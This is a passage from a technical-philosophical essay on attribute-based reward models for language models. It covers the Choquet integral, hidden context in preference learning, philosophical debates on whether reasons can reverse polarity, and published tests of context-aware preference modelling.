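The Choquet integral is a general way to let attributes interact while keeping the rule that a higher score on an attribute never lowers the overall score. It gives a weight μ(*T*) to every set *T* of attributes, instead of to each attribute alone. The empty set has a weight of 0, the full set has a weight of 1, and adding an attribute to a set never lowers its weight.

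To calculate the reward, sort the scores from lowest to highest, *s*₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ *s*₍ₖ₎, and let *s*₍₀₎ = 0. Let *T*ᵢ be the set of attributes in positions *i* to *k* of that order. Then

$$C = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \bigl(s_{(i)} - s_{(i-1)}\bigr)\,\mu(T_i)$$

The formula multiplies each step up in score by the weight of the set of attributes that reach it. If the weight of every set is the sum of its members' weights, the formula reduces to an ordinary weighted sum.

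In the apology example, let μ be 0 for the apology alone, 0.6 for the correction alone and 1 for both. The four responses then get the same rewards as they did with the product attribute (0, 0, 0.6 and 1). The formula also works for partial scores. If a response scores 0.8 for its apology and 0.3 for its correction, both attributes reach 0.3, which contributes 0.3 × 1. Only the apology scores higher, and its additional 0.5 contributes 0.5 × 0. The reward is 0.3, compared with 0.18 for the same partial correction without an apology, so the apology raises the reward, but only until its score matches the correction's.

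The Choquet integral can also reduce double counting. A developer could give each of ArmoRM's two helpfulness attributes a weight of 0.5 on its own but give the pair a weight of only 0.55. If both scores were 1, the second attribute would then add only 0.05.

But it can't reverse a reason. Raising one score while the others stay the same can only add that attribute to the sets that reach higher scores, and adding an attribute never lowers a set's weight, so the reward can't fall. The dominance result for weighted sums therefore holds here as well. An empty apology could count against a response only if the apology alone weighed less than the empty set, whose weight is zero, and the definition rules that out. A developer could drop that part of the definition, but would then lose the guarantee that raising a score never lowers the reward.

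The freedom to represent enablers requires setting many weights. For 19 attributes there are 524,286, not counting the two that the definition fixes. Limiting interactions to pairs would reduce the number to 190, or 189 once the weight of the full set is fixed at 1.

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) also replaces the usual sum without allowing reversals. It borrows a statistical model from educational testing that treats the pattern of criteria a response meets as evidence of its quality, so two responses with the same number of points can get different rewards. But the method is meant for criteria that are monotone indicators of quality, which means that meeting one is never evidence of a worse response. That assumption is sensible for "cites a real study" but would be strange for "is funny", since humor can make a response worse.

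### Conditions in neither

Dancy says that a promise would give you no reason to act in the absence of an enabler, such as being able to keep it. Vorobej points out that "absence" here must mean that the enabler is false, not just that the argument leaves it out, because "I promised" still supports "I ought to do it" when nobody mentions whether I am able to. Prompts often leave out conditions that are true or false in the user's life, and neither a gate nor a product of attributes can use a condition that isn't in the text.

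Suppose many people ask a language model for "a short farewell message for a colleague". In 70% of cases the colleague is happily retiring, and a funny message is better than a plain one. In the other 30% the colleague has just been laid off, and the funny message is worse. The users know which case they are in and choose accordingly, but that information isn't in the prompt.

The funny message therefore wins 70% of the comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this means its reward is higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Humour now looks like a moderately strong reason in every case, although it is a strong reason for the message in some cases and against it in others. If the language model always writes the message with the higher reward, it will write the wrong one 30% of the time.

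With an even split, the lead would be zero, and humour would appear disabled. If 70% of the colleagues had been laid off, a signed weight could make humour count against the message, but the best nonnegative weight would be zero. A weight near zero can therefore mean that a feature doesn't matter, or that it matters a great deal in opposite directions.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this kind of missing information "hidden context". It covers anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not given to the reward model, including the annotator's identity and the instructions they followed. ArmoRM's gate was trained on ten datasets, so differences between their instructions could also be hidden context, unless the prompts reveal them.

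They proved that standard preference learning combines hidden contexts according to the Borda count, a voting rule. A response's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another candidate:

$$\mathrm{BC}(A) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{B} P(A \text{ beats } B)$$

Here *n* is the number of candidates. Comparing a candidate with itself adds the same amount to every count, so it doesn't affect the order. The learned rewards rank the responses in the same order as their Borda counts. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can assign any number to any response. A weighted sum of fixed attributes is more constrained, so it may only approximate this order.

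The Borda count can produce surprising results, because it depends on which other responses are in the data. Suppose there is also a warm message. People whose colleague is retiring prefer funny to warm to plain, and people whose colleague was laid off prefer warm to plain to funny. Now add a curt message, which everybody likes less than the plain one, except that people with a laid-off colleague still put the funny one last. Averaging only over a message's rivals gives:

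| Message | Average without the curt message | Average with the curt message |
|---|---|---|
| Funny | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Warm | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Plain | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| Curt | – | 0.10 |

Adding a message that almost nobody wants moves the warm message into first place, although 70% of users still prefer the funny one. The funny message beats every rival head to head, which makes it a Condorcet winner in voting theory. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the failure to choose such winners among the defects that preference learning inherits from the Borda count. The result depended on the choice of candidates, and a different set could just as easily have favoured the funny message, though the failure seems rather fortunate here because a warm message is unlikely to upset anyone.

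A deeper problem is that comparisons record which response a user prefers but not by how much. Suppose 70% of messages go to retiring colleagues and 30% to colleagues who were laid off. If a funny message is better than a plain one by 1 unit for a retiring colleague and worse by 1 unit for a laid-off colleague, it is better on average by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 units. If it is worse by 5 units for a laid-off colleague, it is worse on average by 1.5 − 0.7 = 0.8 units. Users make the same choices in both cases, so no amount of comparison data can distinguish the two. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that even unlimited comparisons cannot always reveal which response has the higher expected utility.

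They also tested the effect of hidden context on real data, using Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Annotators judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, but a reward model trained on both halves isn't told which standard the annotator used. Giving dangerous instructions can count in favor of a response by the first standard and against it by the second, so this is a plausible case of hidden polarity reversal.

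The researchers trained reward models on each half and on the combined data. They then gave the models pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a language model into producing harmful content. One response in each pair was safe and the other was harmful.

| Training data | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
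| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model's preference for harmful responses lies between those of the other two, as would be expected if training had averaged the two standards. The prompt often contains enough information for a reward model to identify a dangerous request, so missing information is not the whole problem. A gate might therefore recover some of the context.

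To address this, Siththaranjan and colleagues have the reward model output a range of possible utilities for each response instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that something outside the text matters. On one version of their measure, the visible text accounted for 89% of the variation in utility when they trained on helpfulness alone, 77% on harmlessness alone, and only 53% on both combined.

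They then ranked responses by the pessimistic end of the range. With their best-performing version, the share of jailbreak prompts on which the model preferred the harmful response fell to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, slightly below that of the ordinary combined model. That is a good trade if harm is the main worry. For the farewell message, though, ranking this way would probably favour the plain message over the funny one even when the colleague is retiring. The language model would do better to ask why the colleague is leaving. The answer would then be part of the conversation that the gate takes as input, and a signed gate could give humour the right polarity.

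## Whether reversals can be redescribed as fixed reasons

The case for negative weights assumes that humour itself can turn from a reason for a message into a reason against it. Many philosophers would deny this. They would say that a funny farewell to someone who has just been laid off is bad because it is callous, and that callousness counts against any message. If every apparent reversal can be explained this way, nonnegative weights are enough, and developers should focus on finding the right attributes.

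### One reason switched off, another present

Dancy's best-known reversal concerns people who enjoy humiliating others, whose enjoyment he takes to be a reason not to help them. Tucker notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that Garrett Cullity and Ralf Bader deny that this is an example of holism. Neither is an atomist. Cullity has defended disablers at length, and Bader is among those who use an amplifier to explain a parent's special concern for a child. So one can accept that context strengthens and disables reasons but doubt that it has reversed one here.

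The simplest explanation without a reversal is that cruelty disables the enjoyment, so that it counts for nothing, and that the victim's humiliation is a separate reason not to help. To compare this explanation with Dancy's, imagine two bullies who would humiliate the same person equally badly. One would enjoy it, and the other would do it as a chore. Suppose that the humiliation contributes −10 to the case for helping and that enjoyment normally contributes 5.

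| What cruelty does to the enjoyment | Case for helping the joyless bully | Case for helping the gleeful bully |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the humiliation outweighs it) | −10 | −5 |
| Disables it | −10 | −10 |
| Reverses it | −10 | −15 |

Anyone who thinks it is worse to help the gleeful bully therefore needs more than a disabler. (This is easy to confuse with the thought that he is a worse person.) They can still avoid a reversal by saying that pleasure in cruelty is bad in itself and always counts against helping. The total of −15 would then be −10 for the humiliation and −5 for the malicious pleasure.

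### Fuller facts

"Malicious pleasure" describes the bully's state more fully than "enjoyment" does, and ordinary pleasures can also be described more fully. Perhaps the reason to help people do what they enjoy is that their enjoyment would be innocent. The bully's enjoyment isn't innocent, so the usual reason to help is missing rather than reversed.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz defended a general view of this kind, on which the fact people cite as their reason is only part of a "complete" reason, which also includes the circumstances that make that fact count. McNaughton and Rawling argue in *Contours of the Practical Landscape* that this threatens holism, because the more a reason includes, the harder it is for its polarity to switch.

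Their example is a winter's day in Moscow. The cold is normally a reason to wear your coat, but your hosts would be impressed if you went without it. A defender of complete reasons can replace the fact that it is cold with two longer facts. The fact that it is cold and you would be uncomfortable without a coat is a reason to wear one, while the fact that it is cold and your hosts would admire your endurance is a reason not to.

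The same split works in a reward model. If the model's only attribute is how warmly you dress, its weight must be positive on an ordinary day and negative when impressing your hosts matters more. That attribute can be replaced with two, comfort and impressiveness. For example, wearing the coat might score 0.9 on comfort and 0.2 on impressiveness, and going without it 0.3 and 0.8. With weights of 0.7 on comfort and 0.3 on impressiveness, the coat wins by 0.69 to 0.45. With the weights swapped, it loses by 0.41 to 0.65. Both weights are positive in each case, so the reversal is now only a change in their relative size.

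Roger Crisp's objection to Dancy suggests why such replacements might always be available. In *Ethics without reasons?*, Crisp (2007) points out that Dancy's examples involve non-ultimate reasons, which count only because of something further. The cold, for instance, matters because of the discomfort it causes. Such examples leave open whether ultimate reasons ever change. Crisp finds it hard to believe that the suffering of a non-rational being could ever fail to count against causing it.

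Crisp's main target is a strong holism that allows no invariant reasons. A short reply on the particularist's behalf, *Crisp's ‘Ethics Without Reasons?’* (2007), concedes that invariant reasons conflict with Dancy's leading formulation of holism and proposes a better one. A weaker holism, on which some reasons vary and others don't, is enough to raise a problem for nonnegative weights. Crisp's invariant reason would justify a nonnegative weight on avoiding suffering, but not on length.

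McNaughton and Rawling also believe in some invariant reasons, which they call universal. They agree with Dancy that lying is unobjectionable in games that call for it. But they think that when there is a moral reason not to lie, the lie also harms an innocent person or breaks faith with someone, and that these facts always count against an act.

They add that a universal reason against an act can also count in favour of it. Suppose someone threatens to inflict undeserved harm on several people unless you inflict it on one. The fact that your act would cause undeserved harm still counts against it, but now also counts in its favour, because causing this harm would prevent more. If these contributions are −10 and 30, a model with a single coefficient for harm can represent only their sum, 20, which looks like a reversal. Separate attributes for harm caused and harm prevented would represent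 both contributions.

When the description of a reason already includes a moral judgement, saying that the reason always counts the same way can be uninformative. McNaughton and Rawling admit that it may not be very interesting to learn that breaches of fidelity always count against an act, since this is partly what "fidelity" means. Similarly, if "innocent" just means "of the kind that counts in favour", it is trivially true that innocent enjoyment always counts in favour.

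### What favours an act and what enables it to

Dancy answers that the idea of a complete reason conflates two roles, favouring an action and enabling something else to favour it. The fact that people would enjoy the activity favours helping them. The innocence of their enjoyment enables that fact to favour helping, but it isn't part of the reason, just as your ability to keep a promise isn't part of your reason to keep it.

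McNaughton and Rawling call reasons of Dancy's sort "compact", and they show the problem with putting no limit on what a reason can include. A reason that includes all its circumstances can occur only in those exact circumstances, so its polarity can't vary between situations. Holism would then be false, but this would have nothing to do with how context works.

This is a good reply to the most extreme version of the redescription strategy, but "innocent enjoyment" combines far fewer features and occurs in many situations. To exclude innocence from the reason, Dancy needs an independent way to tell a reason from an enabler. Tucker takes one from Bader, on which a reason determines what we should value and for whose or what sake we should act, whereas a modifier affects only how much. By this standard Dancy seems right about innocence, because a kind friend helps you for the sake of your enjoyment,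 not its innocence.

The same standard gives less support to Dancy's reversal. Someone who refuses to help a bully normally does so for the victim's sake. It would be rather odd to refuse because of the bully's enjoyment, unless the thought is that malicious pleasure is bad in itself. Bader's distinction therefore supports the existence of enablers, but also his and Cullity's doubts about the humiliation case.

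Another critic, Tsu (2018), rejects the distinction between reasons and enablers altogether. *Reason Holism, Individuation, and Embeddedness* argues that a feature picked out independently of its context cannot keep its status as a reason. If that is right, the enabler is not something separate that can come and go while the reason stays the same. Tsu does not offer this as a defence of atomism, which faces the same constraint.

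Dancy could accept that the enjoyment stops being a reason to help when the context is cruel instead of innocent. But it doesn't follow that the innocent context was part of the reason. In the same way, a man must be married to be a husband, but his marriage is not part of him.

### Schroeder's shallower holism

Mark Schroeder accepts the holists' cases but disputes their significance, calling holism interesting and important "but not deep". In *Holism, Weight, and Undercutting*, Schroeder (2008) compares a reason's weight to the claim that all swans are white. You could describe almost the entire world without settling that claim, because there might be a black swan in the part you left out. Similarly, a reason's weight depends on there being nothing anywhere that attenuates it. Weight therefore depends on everything else, but general principles can still govern it.

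Schroeder also doubts that disablers differ in kind from attenuators. Suppose you see Tom Grabit leave the library, pull a book from under his shirt, cackle and hurry off. You have a good reason to believe that he stole a book. Many philosophers judge that if Tom has an identical twin, what you saw is no longer a reason to believe this. Schroeder adds a third identical sibling. It would now be even worse to conclude that Tom did it, so the twin must have weakened your reason without eliminating it.

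If Tom and his identical siblings are all equally likely to have been at the library, the probability that you saw Tom is 1/2 with one sibling, 1/3 with two and 1/4 with three, and it never reaches zero. Schroeder proposes that disabling is the limiting case of attenuation, and that we often say there is "no reason" when there is only a reason too weak to mention.

Other facts can weaken an attenuator. If the twins' mother tells you that Tom's only brother is in Thailand all week, your original reason recovers most of its weight, unless you know that she is a notorious liar. A gate could in principle account for all of these facts if they are in the prompt, because it can compute a weight from any combination of them.

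Schroeder's account suits a softmax gate well. A softmax weight can't reach zero, but that hardly matters if disabled reasons are often just very weak ones.

But his argument does not help with reversals. McNaughton and Rawling describe a change of polarity as a decline in strength that continues past zero. However many siblings Tom has, what you saw never becomes evidence that he is innocent, and the softmax weight never becomes negative. The evidence does change direction in Dancy's example of the gun in the butler's cupboard.

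### Restricted Addition

Tucker's principle of Restricted Addition is the closest thing in the philosophical literature to the formula for an attribute-based reward. According to the principle, the reasons for an option add up if all conditions and modifiers are held fixed, the reasons are fundamental and don't overlap, and the option is maximal.

Heat and rain are each reasons not to go for a run, but together they can be a weaker reason than either alone, because the rain cools you down. Suppose the heat alone counts 6 against running, the rain alone counts 5, and the two together count 4. Adding the separate weights gives 11, which is too high. Tucker replies that heat and rain matter only because they make the run miserable. On this view the misery is the fundamental reason, meaning it doesn't get its force from another reason, and it counts 4 when the run is both hot and rainy.

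Tucker's ban on overlap requires that a sum count everything exactly once, which may mean subtracting whatever two reasons share. A maximal option is one specified in full detail, such as a particular run at a particular time and pace rather than just "getting some exercise".

| Restricted Addition | A sum gated only by the prompt |
|---|---|
| Context fixes the weights before addition | Only context in the prompt does |
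| The reasons are fundamental | Depends on the list of attributes |
| The reasons don't overlap | ArmoRM keeps near-duplicates and subtracts nothing for them |
| The options are maximal | Yes, because the model scores complete responses |
| A feature can count for or against | Not if the weights are nonnegative |

Tucker's principle closely matches a gate with nonnegative weights, except that the principle lets context set a feature's sign as well as its magnitude before the addition, while the gate can set only the magnitude.

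For Tucker, "holding fixed all conditions and modifiers" includes holding fixed features of the option itself, so the same reason may have different weights in two options open to the same person. His example of an act that benefits both Bert and Ernie relies on this, because each benefit attenuates the other. ArmoRM's gate, by contrast, must give both responses to a prompt the same weights, so Restricted Addition is much more permissive than a gated sum.

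The restriction to fundamental reasons can help developers choose which attributes to score. Length is a poor candidate for a fundamental reason, since extra words matter only because they waste the reader's time or tell the reader something useful. Scoring wasted time and useful information instead of length would be better suited to addition. It would also be better suited to nonnegative weights, if each attribute is scored so that higher is better.

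### Whether a shifting reason is still a reason

Selim Berker argues that particularists give context so large a role that they can no longer explain what a reason is. According to Lechler (2012), in *Do Particularists Have a Coherent Notion of a Reason for Action?*, Berker objects to their combining holism with the claim that no finite formula leads from the reasons in a situation to the right act.

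Berker thinks it makes sense to call something a reason for an act only if it strengthens the total case for the act, and a reason against only if it weakens that case. He calls a method of combining reasons "quasi-additive" if it meets this condition. Particularists say that nobody can write down the correct method, so Berker asks how they could know that it is quasi-additive.

He gives an example in which a reason's apparent contribution is misleading. Let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be the signed weights of two reasons, and let the total be

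$$t = \begin{cases} r_1 + r_2 - 500 & \text{if } r_1 = 10 \\ r_1 + r_2 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

When *r*₁ is 10, subtracting 500 is the same as subtracting 50*r*₁, so the total is also −49*r*₁ + *r*₂. A reason with a weight of 10 in favour of the act has therefore contributed −490, even though the calculation looks like ordinary addition with an occasional penalty.

Lechler replies that particularists needn't allow anything so strange. Suppose we add up the reasons in some contexts, and in others double the weight of the reasons against before adding. Every reason then moves the total in the right direction, even if no finite formula specifies which contexts require doubling. Lechler also argues that particularists don't need to prove that the method is quasi-additive everywhere. It may be enough that nothing in their view rules this out, or that reasons have worked this way in every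 case so far.

Berker's argument does not count against gated reward models, because a gate is a finite formula, though a long one, and a developer can calculate its output for any prompt. The argument is also compatible with negative weights. If humour has a negative weight for some prompt, it is a reason against a response there and lowers the total, as such a reason should. Quasi-additivity restricts what a reason does once its polarity is settled, but it allows the polarity to vary between prompts.

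Dancy rejects quasi-additivity. He compares reasons to rats because two that are supposed to be on the same side may turn on each other. Lechler illustrates the point with a bar that has live music. The music is a reason to go, but the musicians are bad, which is a reason not to. You then learn that they play folk. You don't much like folk, but you mind bad playing less in it, so you become more inclined to go.

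To use invented numbers, suppose the live music contributes 5, the bad playing −10 and the folk −2, and the folk attenuates the bad playing to −4. The total is −5 before you learn about the folk and −1 afterwards, so the folk improves the total by 4 even though it is a reason against going. Lechler resolves this by separating a reason's direct contribution, here −2, from its indirect contribution through other reasons, here 6. Talk of reasons makes sense as long as the direct contribution has the right sign.

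This matters for anyone who infers polarity from changes in a reward. If *a* is 1 when the musicians are bad, and *b* is 1 when the music is folk, the total for a bar with live music is

$$5 - 10a - 2b + 6ab$$

Switching to folk lowers the total by 2 if the musicians are good and raises it by 4 if they are bad. On Lechler's description, folk counts directly against the bar in both cases, and the product *ab* makes its polarity appear to reverse. If the weights in a sum depend only on the prompt, one attribute's score can't affect another's weight, so it can't make the other attribute appear to reverse.

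### Where the judgement goes

The dispute between reversal and redescription looks different when applied to attribute heads, which can be descriptive or evaluative. A descriptive head measures a feature of a response, such as its length, but not whether that feature is good. An evaluative head, such as one for helpfulness, scores how good a response is in some respect, and usually has to take the prompt into account to do so.

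Suppose a reward model weights length at 0.2 and helpfulness at 0.6 on every prompt. An extra paragraph raises the length score by 0.1. If the user asked for a thorough explanation, the paragraph also raises helpfulness by 0.05, and the reward rises by 0.05. If the user asked a yes-or-no question, the paragraph lowers helpfulness by 0.05, and the reward falls by 0.01.

So extra text now has the opposite effect, although both weights are positive and neither has changed. The reversal happened inside the helpfulness head. HelpSteer2 includes a judgement of this kind, rating a bare "No" as more helpful than a full sentence.

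A developer can always move a reversal from the gate into a head in this way. If *a*ᵢ(*x*) is a signed weight, then

$$a_i(x)\,s_i(x,y) = |a_i(x)|\,\bigl[\operatorname{sgn}(a_i(x))\,s_i(x,y)\bigr]$$

where sgn is 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. The expression in square brackets is the output of a new head, which reads the prompt and flips the old score whenever the old weight would have been negative. The new weight, |*a*ᵢ(*x*)|, is never negative. For the jokes about a colleague, a head for enjoyment with a weight of −0.3 becomes a head for something like "suitable humour" with a weight of 0.3, and the ranking of the responses stays the same.

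Every reversal that depends on the prompt therefore has a redescription with constant polarity. This shows only that we can't tell from the rewards alone whether the gate or the head caused the reversal. Someone or something must still decide when humour is suitable. Dancy's opponents make that decision part of the reason, while the new head makes it part of the score.

Redescribing a reversal as a fixed reason hides it from the developer. The weights can show that a response won on helpfulness without showing that the helpfulness head rewarded brevity on this prompt and detail on the last one. A signed weight on length would have shown the change directly. In the limit, a single head for overall quality could reproduce any ranking, but the model would then be an ordinary reward model with one extra label. ArmoRM already includes several general quality scores among its attributes, so some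 of its weight may go to judgements that nobody can break down.

An evaluative head can also score responses from too narrow a standpoint. Detailed instructions help a poisoner more than vague ones do, and are worse for that reason. This can be redescribed by saying that danger always counts against a response and that the detailed instructions are more dangerous. The redescription works only if the safety head scores the detailed instructions low enough to outweigh their higher helpfulness score. If it labels both responses as unsafe without distinguishing between them, nonnegative weights will favour the detailed instructions.

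### Reasons or respects in which something is good

Whether a score should ever count against a response depends partly on what the score stands for. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) consider two readings of reward in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward for an act could stand for a reason for or against the act, or for how good or bad the act is in some respect.

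Knoks and Slavkovik find both readings possible but strained, because a standard system has just one reward for each act. Smoking, for example, is good in that it is pleasant and bad in that it damages your health, and a single number can't represent both. They also expect reasons to be more than numbers we can always add, because promises and harms are different kinds of reasons.

Separate attribute scores address the worry about having only one number and make it easier to choose between the readings. An evaluative score fits the idea of goodness in a respect. For example, a more honest response is better in respect of honesty, and the weight represents how much honesty matters here, so a nonnegative weight is the natural choice. Length is at most a feature that can give a reason for or against a response, not a respect in which a response is good, so a nonnegative weight on a length score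 needs a separate defence.

Knoks and Slavkovik apply their framework to a system by Manel Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, which has a separate reward for each of several values. The system ranks the values in a fixed order and learns to satisfy the highest as fully as possible, then the next highest, and so on. Knoks and Slavkovik welcome the separate rewards because they leave room for different kinds of moral reason. But they object that the values always have the same relative importance. A child's life outweighs a promise to meet a friend, but in other situations a promise might matter more than someone's welfare.

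A gate with nonnegative weights would answer this objection, because it can weight honesty more heavily than kindness on one prompt and less heavily on another. The objection concerns the relative importance of reasons, not whether they count for or against an action, so it doesn't support negative weights.

Another of Knoks and Slavkovik's criticisms applies more directly to gated sums. They discuss a program that researchers trained to play Pac-Man without eating ghosts. Its learned rewards mixed the intended moral penalties with the game's ordinary points, so they see no principled basis for calling the resulting behaviour moral. ArmoRM likewise adds a safety score to scores for code style and verbosity. We can't tell from its total whether a response is morally better or just more useful, though the separate scores may help.

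Knoks and Slavkovik also distinguish explaining why an act is right from explaining why something is a reason for it. You can explain why donating to a medical charity is right by pointing out that people are dying, but you need a more substantial moral theory to explain why their dying is a reason to donate. An attribute-based model offers something like the first kind of explanation when it shows that a response was preferred for its honesty. It doesn't explain why honesty counts, and an evaluative head makes it harder to find out which features of the text counted as honest.

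### Choosing between reversal and redescription

Philosophers can argue about whether a fuller fact is the "real" reason without fixing a list of facts in advance. The question is easier to settle for a reward model, because its list is fixed. If the model scores only humour and accuracy, it doesn't help to say that callousness makes the funny farewell bad.

Pairs of responses that differ on one listed attribute and match on all the others are the informative cases, and they can also be used to test a trained model. Suppose two messages to a colleague differ only in how funny they are, and careful judges prefer the less funny one when they know the colleague has been laid off and the funnier one when the colleague is retiring. Humour has then reversed relative to the list of attributes, and only a change to the list or to one of the model's heads can make humour count in the same direction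 in both cases. If the model already has a head for callousness, and the funnier message scores worse on it, the pair doesn't match on the other attributes after all, and it may be right to redescribe the reversal as a fixed reason against callousness.

A new attribute should also help explain the reversal. "Hurtful to the recipient" is a promising candidate, because people can judge it without first deciding whether the joke was a good idea. They could score it on a new set of messages, and the developer could check whether the scores predict when humour becomes unwelcome. "Inappropriately funny" would fit the preferences just as well, but only because judges would have to decide whether humour counts against the message before they could score it, so the attribute would just restate the reversal.

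A new attribute is also easier to justify if it explains several reversals. Hurtfulness might account for unwelcome jokes, blunt criticism and ill-timed congratulations, in which case adding one head would simplify the model. Length is less promising because extra words can waste time, bury the answer, patronise an expert or break a word limit, and a developer who wanted constant polarity would need attributes that cover all of these. A signed weight on length, or a target length that varies with the prompt, is probably simpler.

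## How to test a reward model for polarity reversal, and what tests have found

A test for polarity reversal needs a matched pair of responses and two contexts, such as two farewell messages that differ only in how funny they are, for a colleague who is either retiring or laid off. Let *A* be the funnier message and *B* the plainer one. A tester scores both for a prompt *x*₁, which mentions the retirement, and for a prompt *x*₂, which mentions the layoff. That gives two leads to compare:

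$$\Delta(x_1) = r(x_1,A) - r(x_1,B), \qquad \Delta(x_2) = r(x_2,A) - r(x_2,B)$$

The reward model reverses the polarity of humour if the first lead is positive and the second is negative. If the second lead is smaller but still positive, the layoff has only attenuated the effect of humour, and if it is about zero, the layoff has disabled it.

Matching the responses matters as much as changing the context. If *B* were a sympathetic letter instead of a plainer version of *A*, a change in the winner would show only a preference reversal, which a gate can produce by moving weight from humour to sympathy.

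### Kagan's additive fallacy

Moral philosophers often use matched pairs, but usually in a single context. In 1975 James Rachels described two men who each set out to drown an innocent cousin. One does so, while the other finds his cousin already drowning and stands by. The two men seem equally bad, and Rachels concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die.

*The additive fallacy* (Kagan, 1988) objects to this style of argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Kagan thought the argument assumes that a factor with any moral relevance must make a difference in every matched pair. That in turn assumes that an act's moral status is the sum of separate contributions from its features. If context can change those contributions, the difference between killing and letting die might not matter in a case about two murderous cousins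 but matter a great deal in a hospital. By the same reasoning, if a funnier message wins when a colleague retires, that is no evidence about whether humour improves a message to someone who has lost their job.

How far the result from a matched pair generalises depends on the reward model's architecture. ArmoRM's weights are always positive, so a corrected score that helps one response helps every response to every prompt. Rachels's kind of inference is therefore valid for the polarity of ArmoRM's scores, but only because the architecture builds in the assumption that Kagan disputed. A reward model that outputs a single number has no such restriction, so a tester has to check each context separately.

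Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, discusses a view inspired by Kant with the same structure as the test. On this view, it is better for a virtuous person to be happy than unhappy, but the reverse is true for a vicious person. With invented values, virtue might be worth 4 with happiness and 2 without it, and vice −3 with happiness and −1 without it. Happiness then adds 2 in the first case and subtracts 2 in the second, so no fixed value for happiness can give both results.

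Brown argues that the view is still compatible with additivity, as long as nobody counts overlapping parts twice. The parts that add up can be conditionals such as "if she is virtuous, she is happy", rather than "she is virtuous" and "she is happy", and suitable values for these conditionals can produce almost any values for the wholes. This resembles redescribing a reversal as a fixed reason, because the context becomes part of what gets a value. A tester should therefore fix the list of attributes before looking at the results, because a list chosen afterwards can make nearly any result additive.

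### Data in which the context decides the winner

In 2024 there was little public data for testing whether reward models respond to context, so Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) built the Reasonable Preference Reversal datasets in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*. They start from Amartya Sen's distinction between "basic" value judgments, which are supposed to hold in all circumstances, and non-basic ones. They think most judgments about a language model's responses are non-basic. For example, the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor.

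GPT-4 Turbo wrote the dataset, which has over 20,000 samples. Each prompt comes with two responses and two contexts, and each context favours a different response. The dataset has two versions, one where the context is a criterion, such as using a formal tone, and one where it is a scenario that led the user to write the prompt. Each response is the right choice in one of the two contexts, so a model that ignores the context should get about half the answers right. In a check of 100 samples from each version, people agreed with 97% of the labels for criteria and 95% for scenarios.

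| Model | Accuracy with criteria | Accuracy with scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Any of those below, without context | about 50% | about 50% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 85.0% | 74.5% |
| Mistral RM (7B) | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| Mistral RM, fine-tuned by Pitis and colleagues | 98.5% | 96.2% |

The models are old now, but the pattern is informative. All of them used the context, and all did worse on scenarios. The fine-tuned model had an advantage because its training data came from the same generator as the test data, although its training set contained none of the test prompts. Fine-tuning also raised accuracy from 67.9% to 78.7% on a dataset that another group had built from system prompts.

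Scenarios are probably harder because the model has to work out what the user cares about before it can compare the responses. Pitis and colleagues separate these two steps with an inequality. Let *c* be the true context and *ĉ* the context that the model assumes. Write Δ for the true lead of one response over another, and a hat for the model's estimate:

$$|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}| \;\le\; |\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c| + |\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}|$$

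Suppose the funny farewell should score 0.3 below the other message because the colleague has been laid off. A reward model would score it 0.2 below if the prompt mentioned the layoff, but without that context scores it 0.4 above, as if the colleague were retiring. The total error is 0.7, of which 0.1 comes from misjudging the messages and 0.6 from using the wrong context. A test of polarity should state the context plainly, or a model could fail only because it scored the messages for a different situation.

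But a model can achieve high accuracy on these data without a polarity reversal. In the published example, a user asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One criterion asks for nutritional facts and history, and the other asks for the economic impact on the food industry. Each response covers one of these topics. If the first response scores 0.9 on nutrition and history and 0.1 on economics, and the second scores the reverse, then weights of 0.8 and 0.2 make the first response win by 0.74 to 0.26. Swapping the weights makes the second response win by the same margin. Neither criterion makes economics or nutrition count *against* an essay, so a gate with nonnegative weights and the right two attributes would get both comparisons right.

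The instructions to GPT-4 Turbo made such trades likely. They called for "orthogonal" criteria rather than direct opposites, so conciseness might be paired with accuracy but not with elaboration. They excluded superficial criteria such as level of detail or simplicity, although detail is one of the attributes most likely to reverse. They also required the responses to differ in other ways, as if they came from different language models. These choices were sensible for a varied dataset, but they produce pairs that differ in several ways at once, not matched pairs.

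### Asking for bad answers

Pitis and colleagues came closer to testing polarity in a smaller experiment with "negative criteria". They added an instruction to existing comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on responses, and Preference Bench, a synthetic dataset. The instruction said that the user wanted examples of how an assistant should not respond, so poor responses should get higher ratings. A model that follows this instruction should usually disagree with the original labels.

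The table shows how often each model agreed with the original labels. With the instruction, lower is better.

| Model | Arena, ordinary | Arena, bad examples wanted | Preference Bench, ordinary | Preference Bench, bad examples wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 72.7% | 69.8% | 88.3% | 86.5% |
| Mistral RM (7B) | 77.6% | 64.8% | 89.4% | 50.5% |
| Fine-tuned Mistral RM | 77.2% | 51.8% | 91.3% | 29.3% |
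| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.0% | 39.3% | 85.4% | 30.9% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 77.8% | 35.2% | 91.6% | 30.8% |

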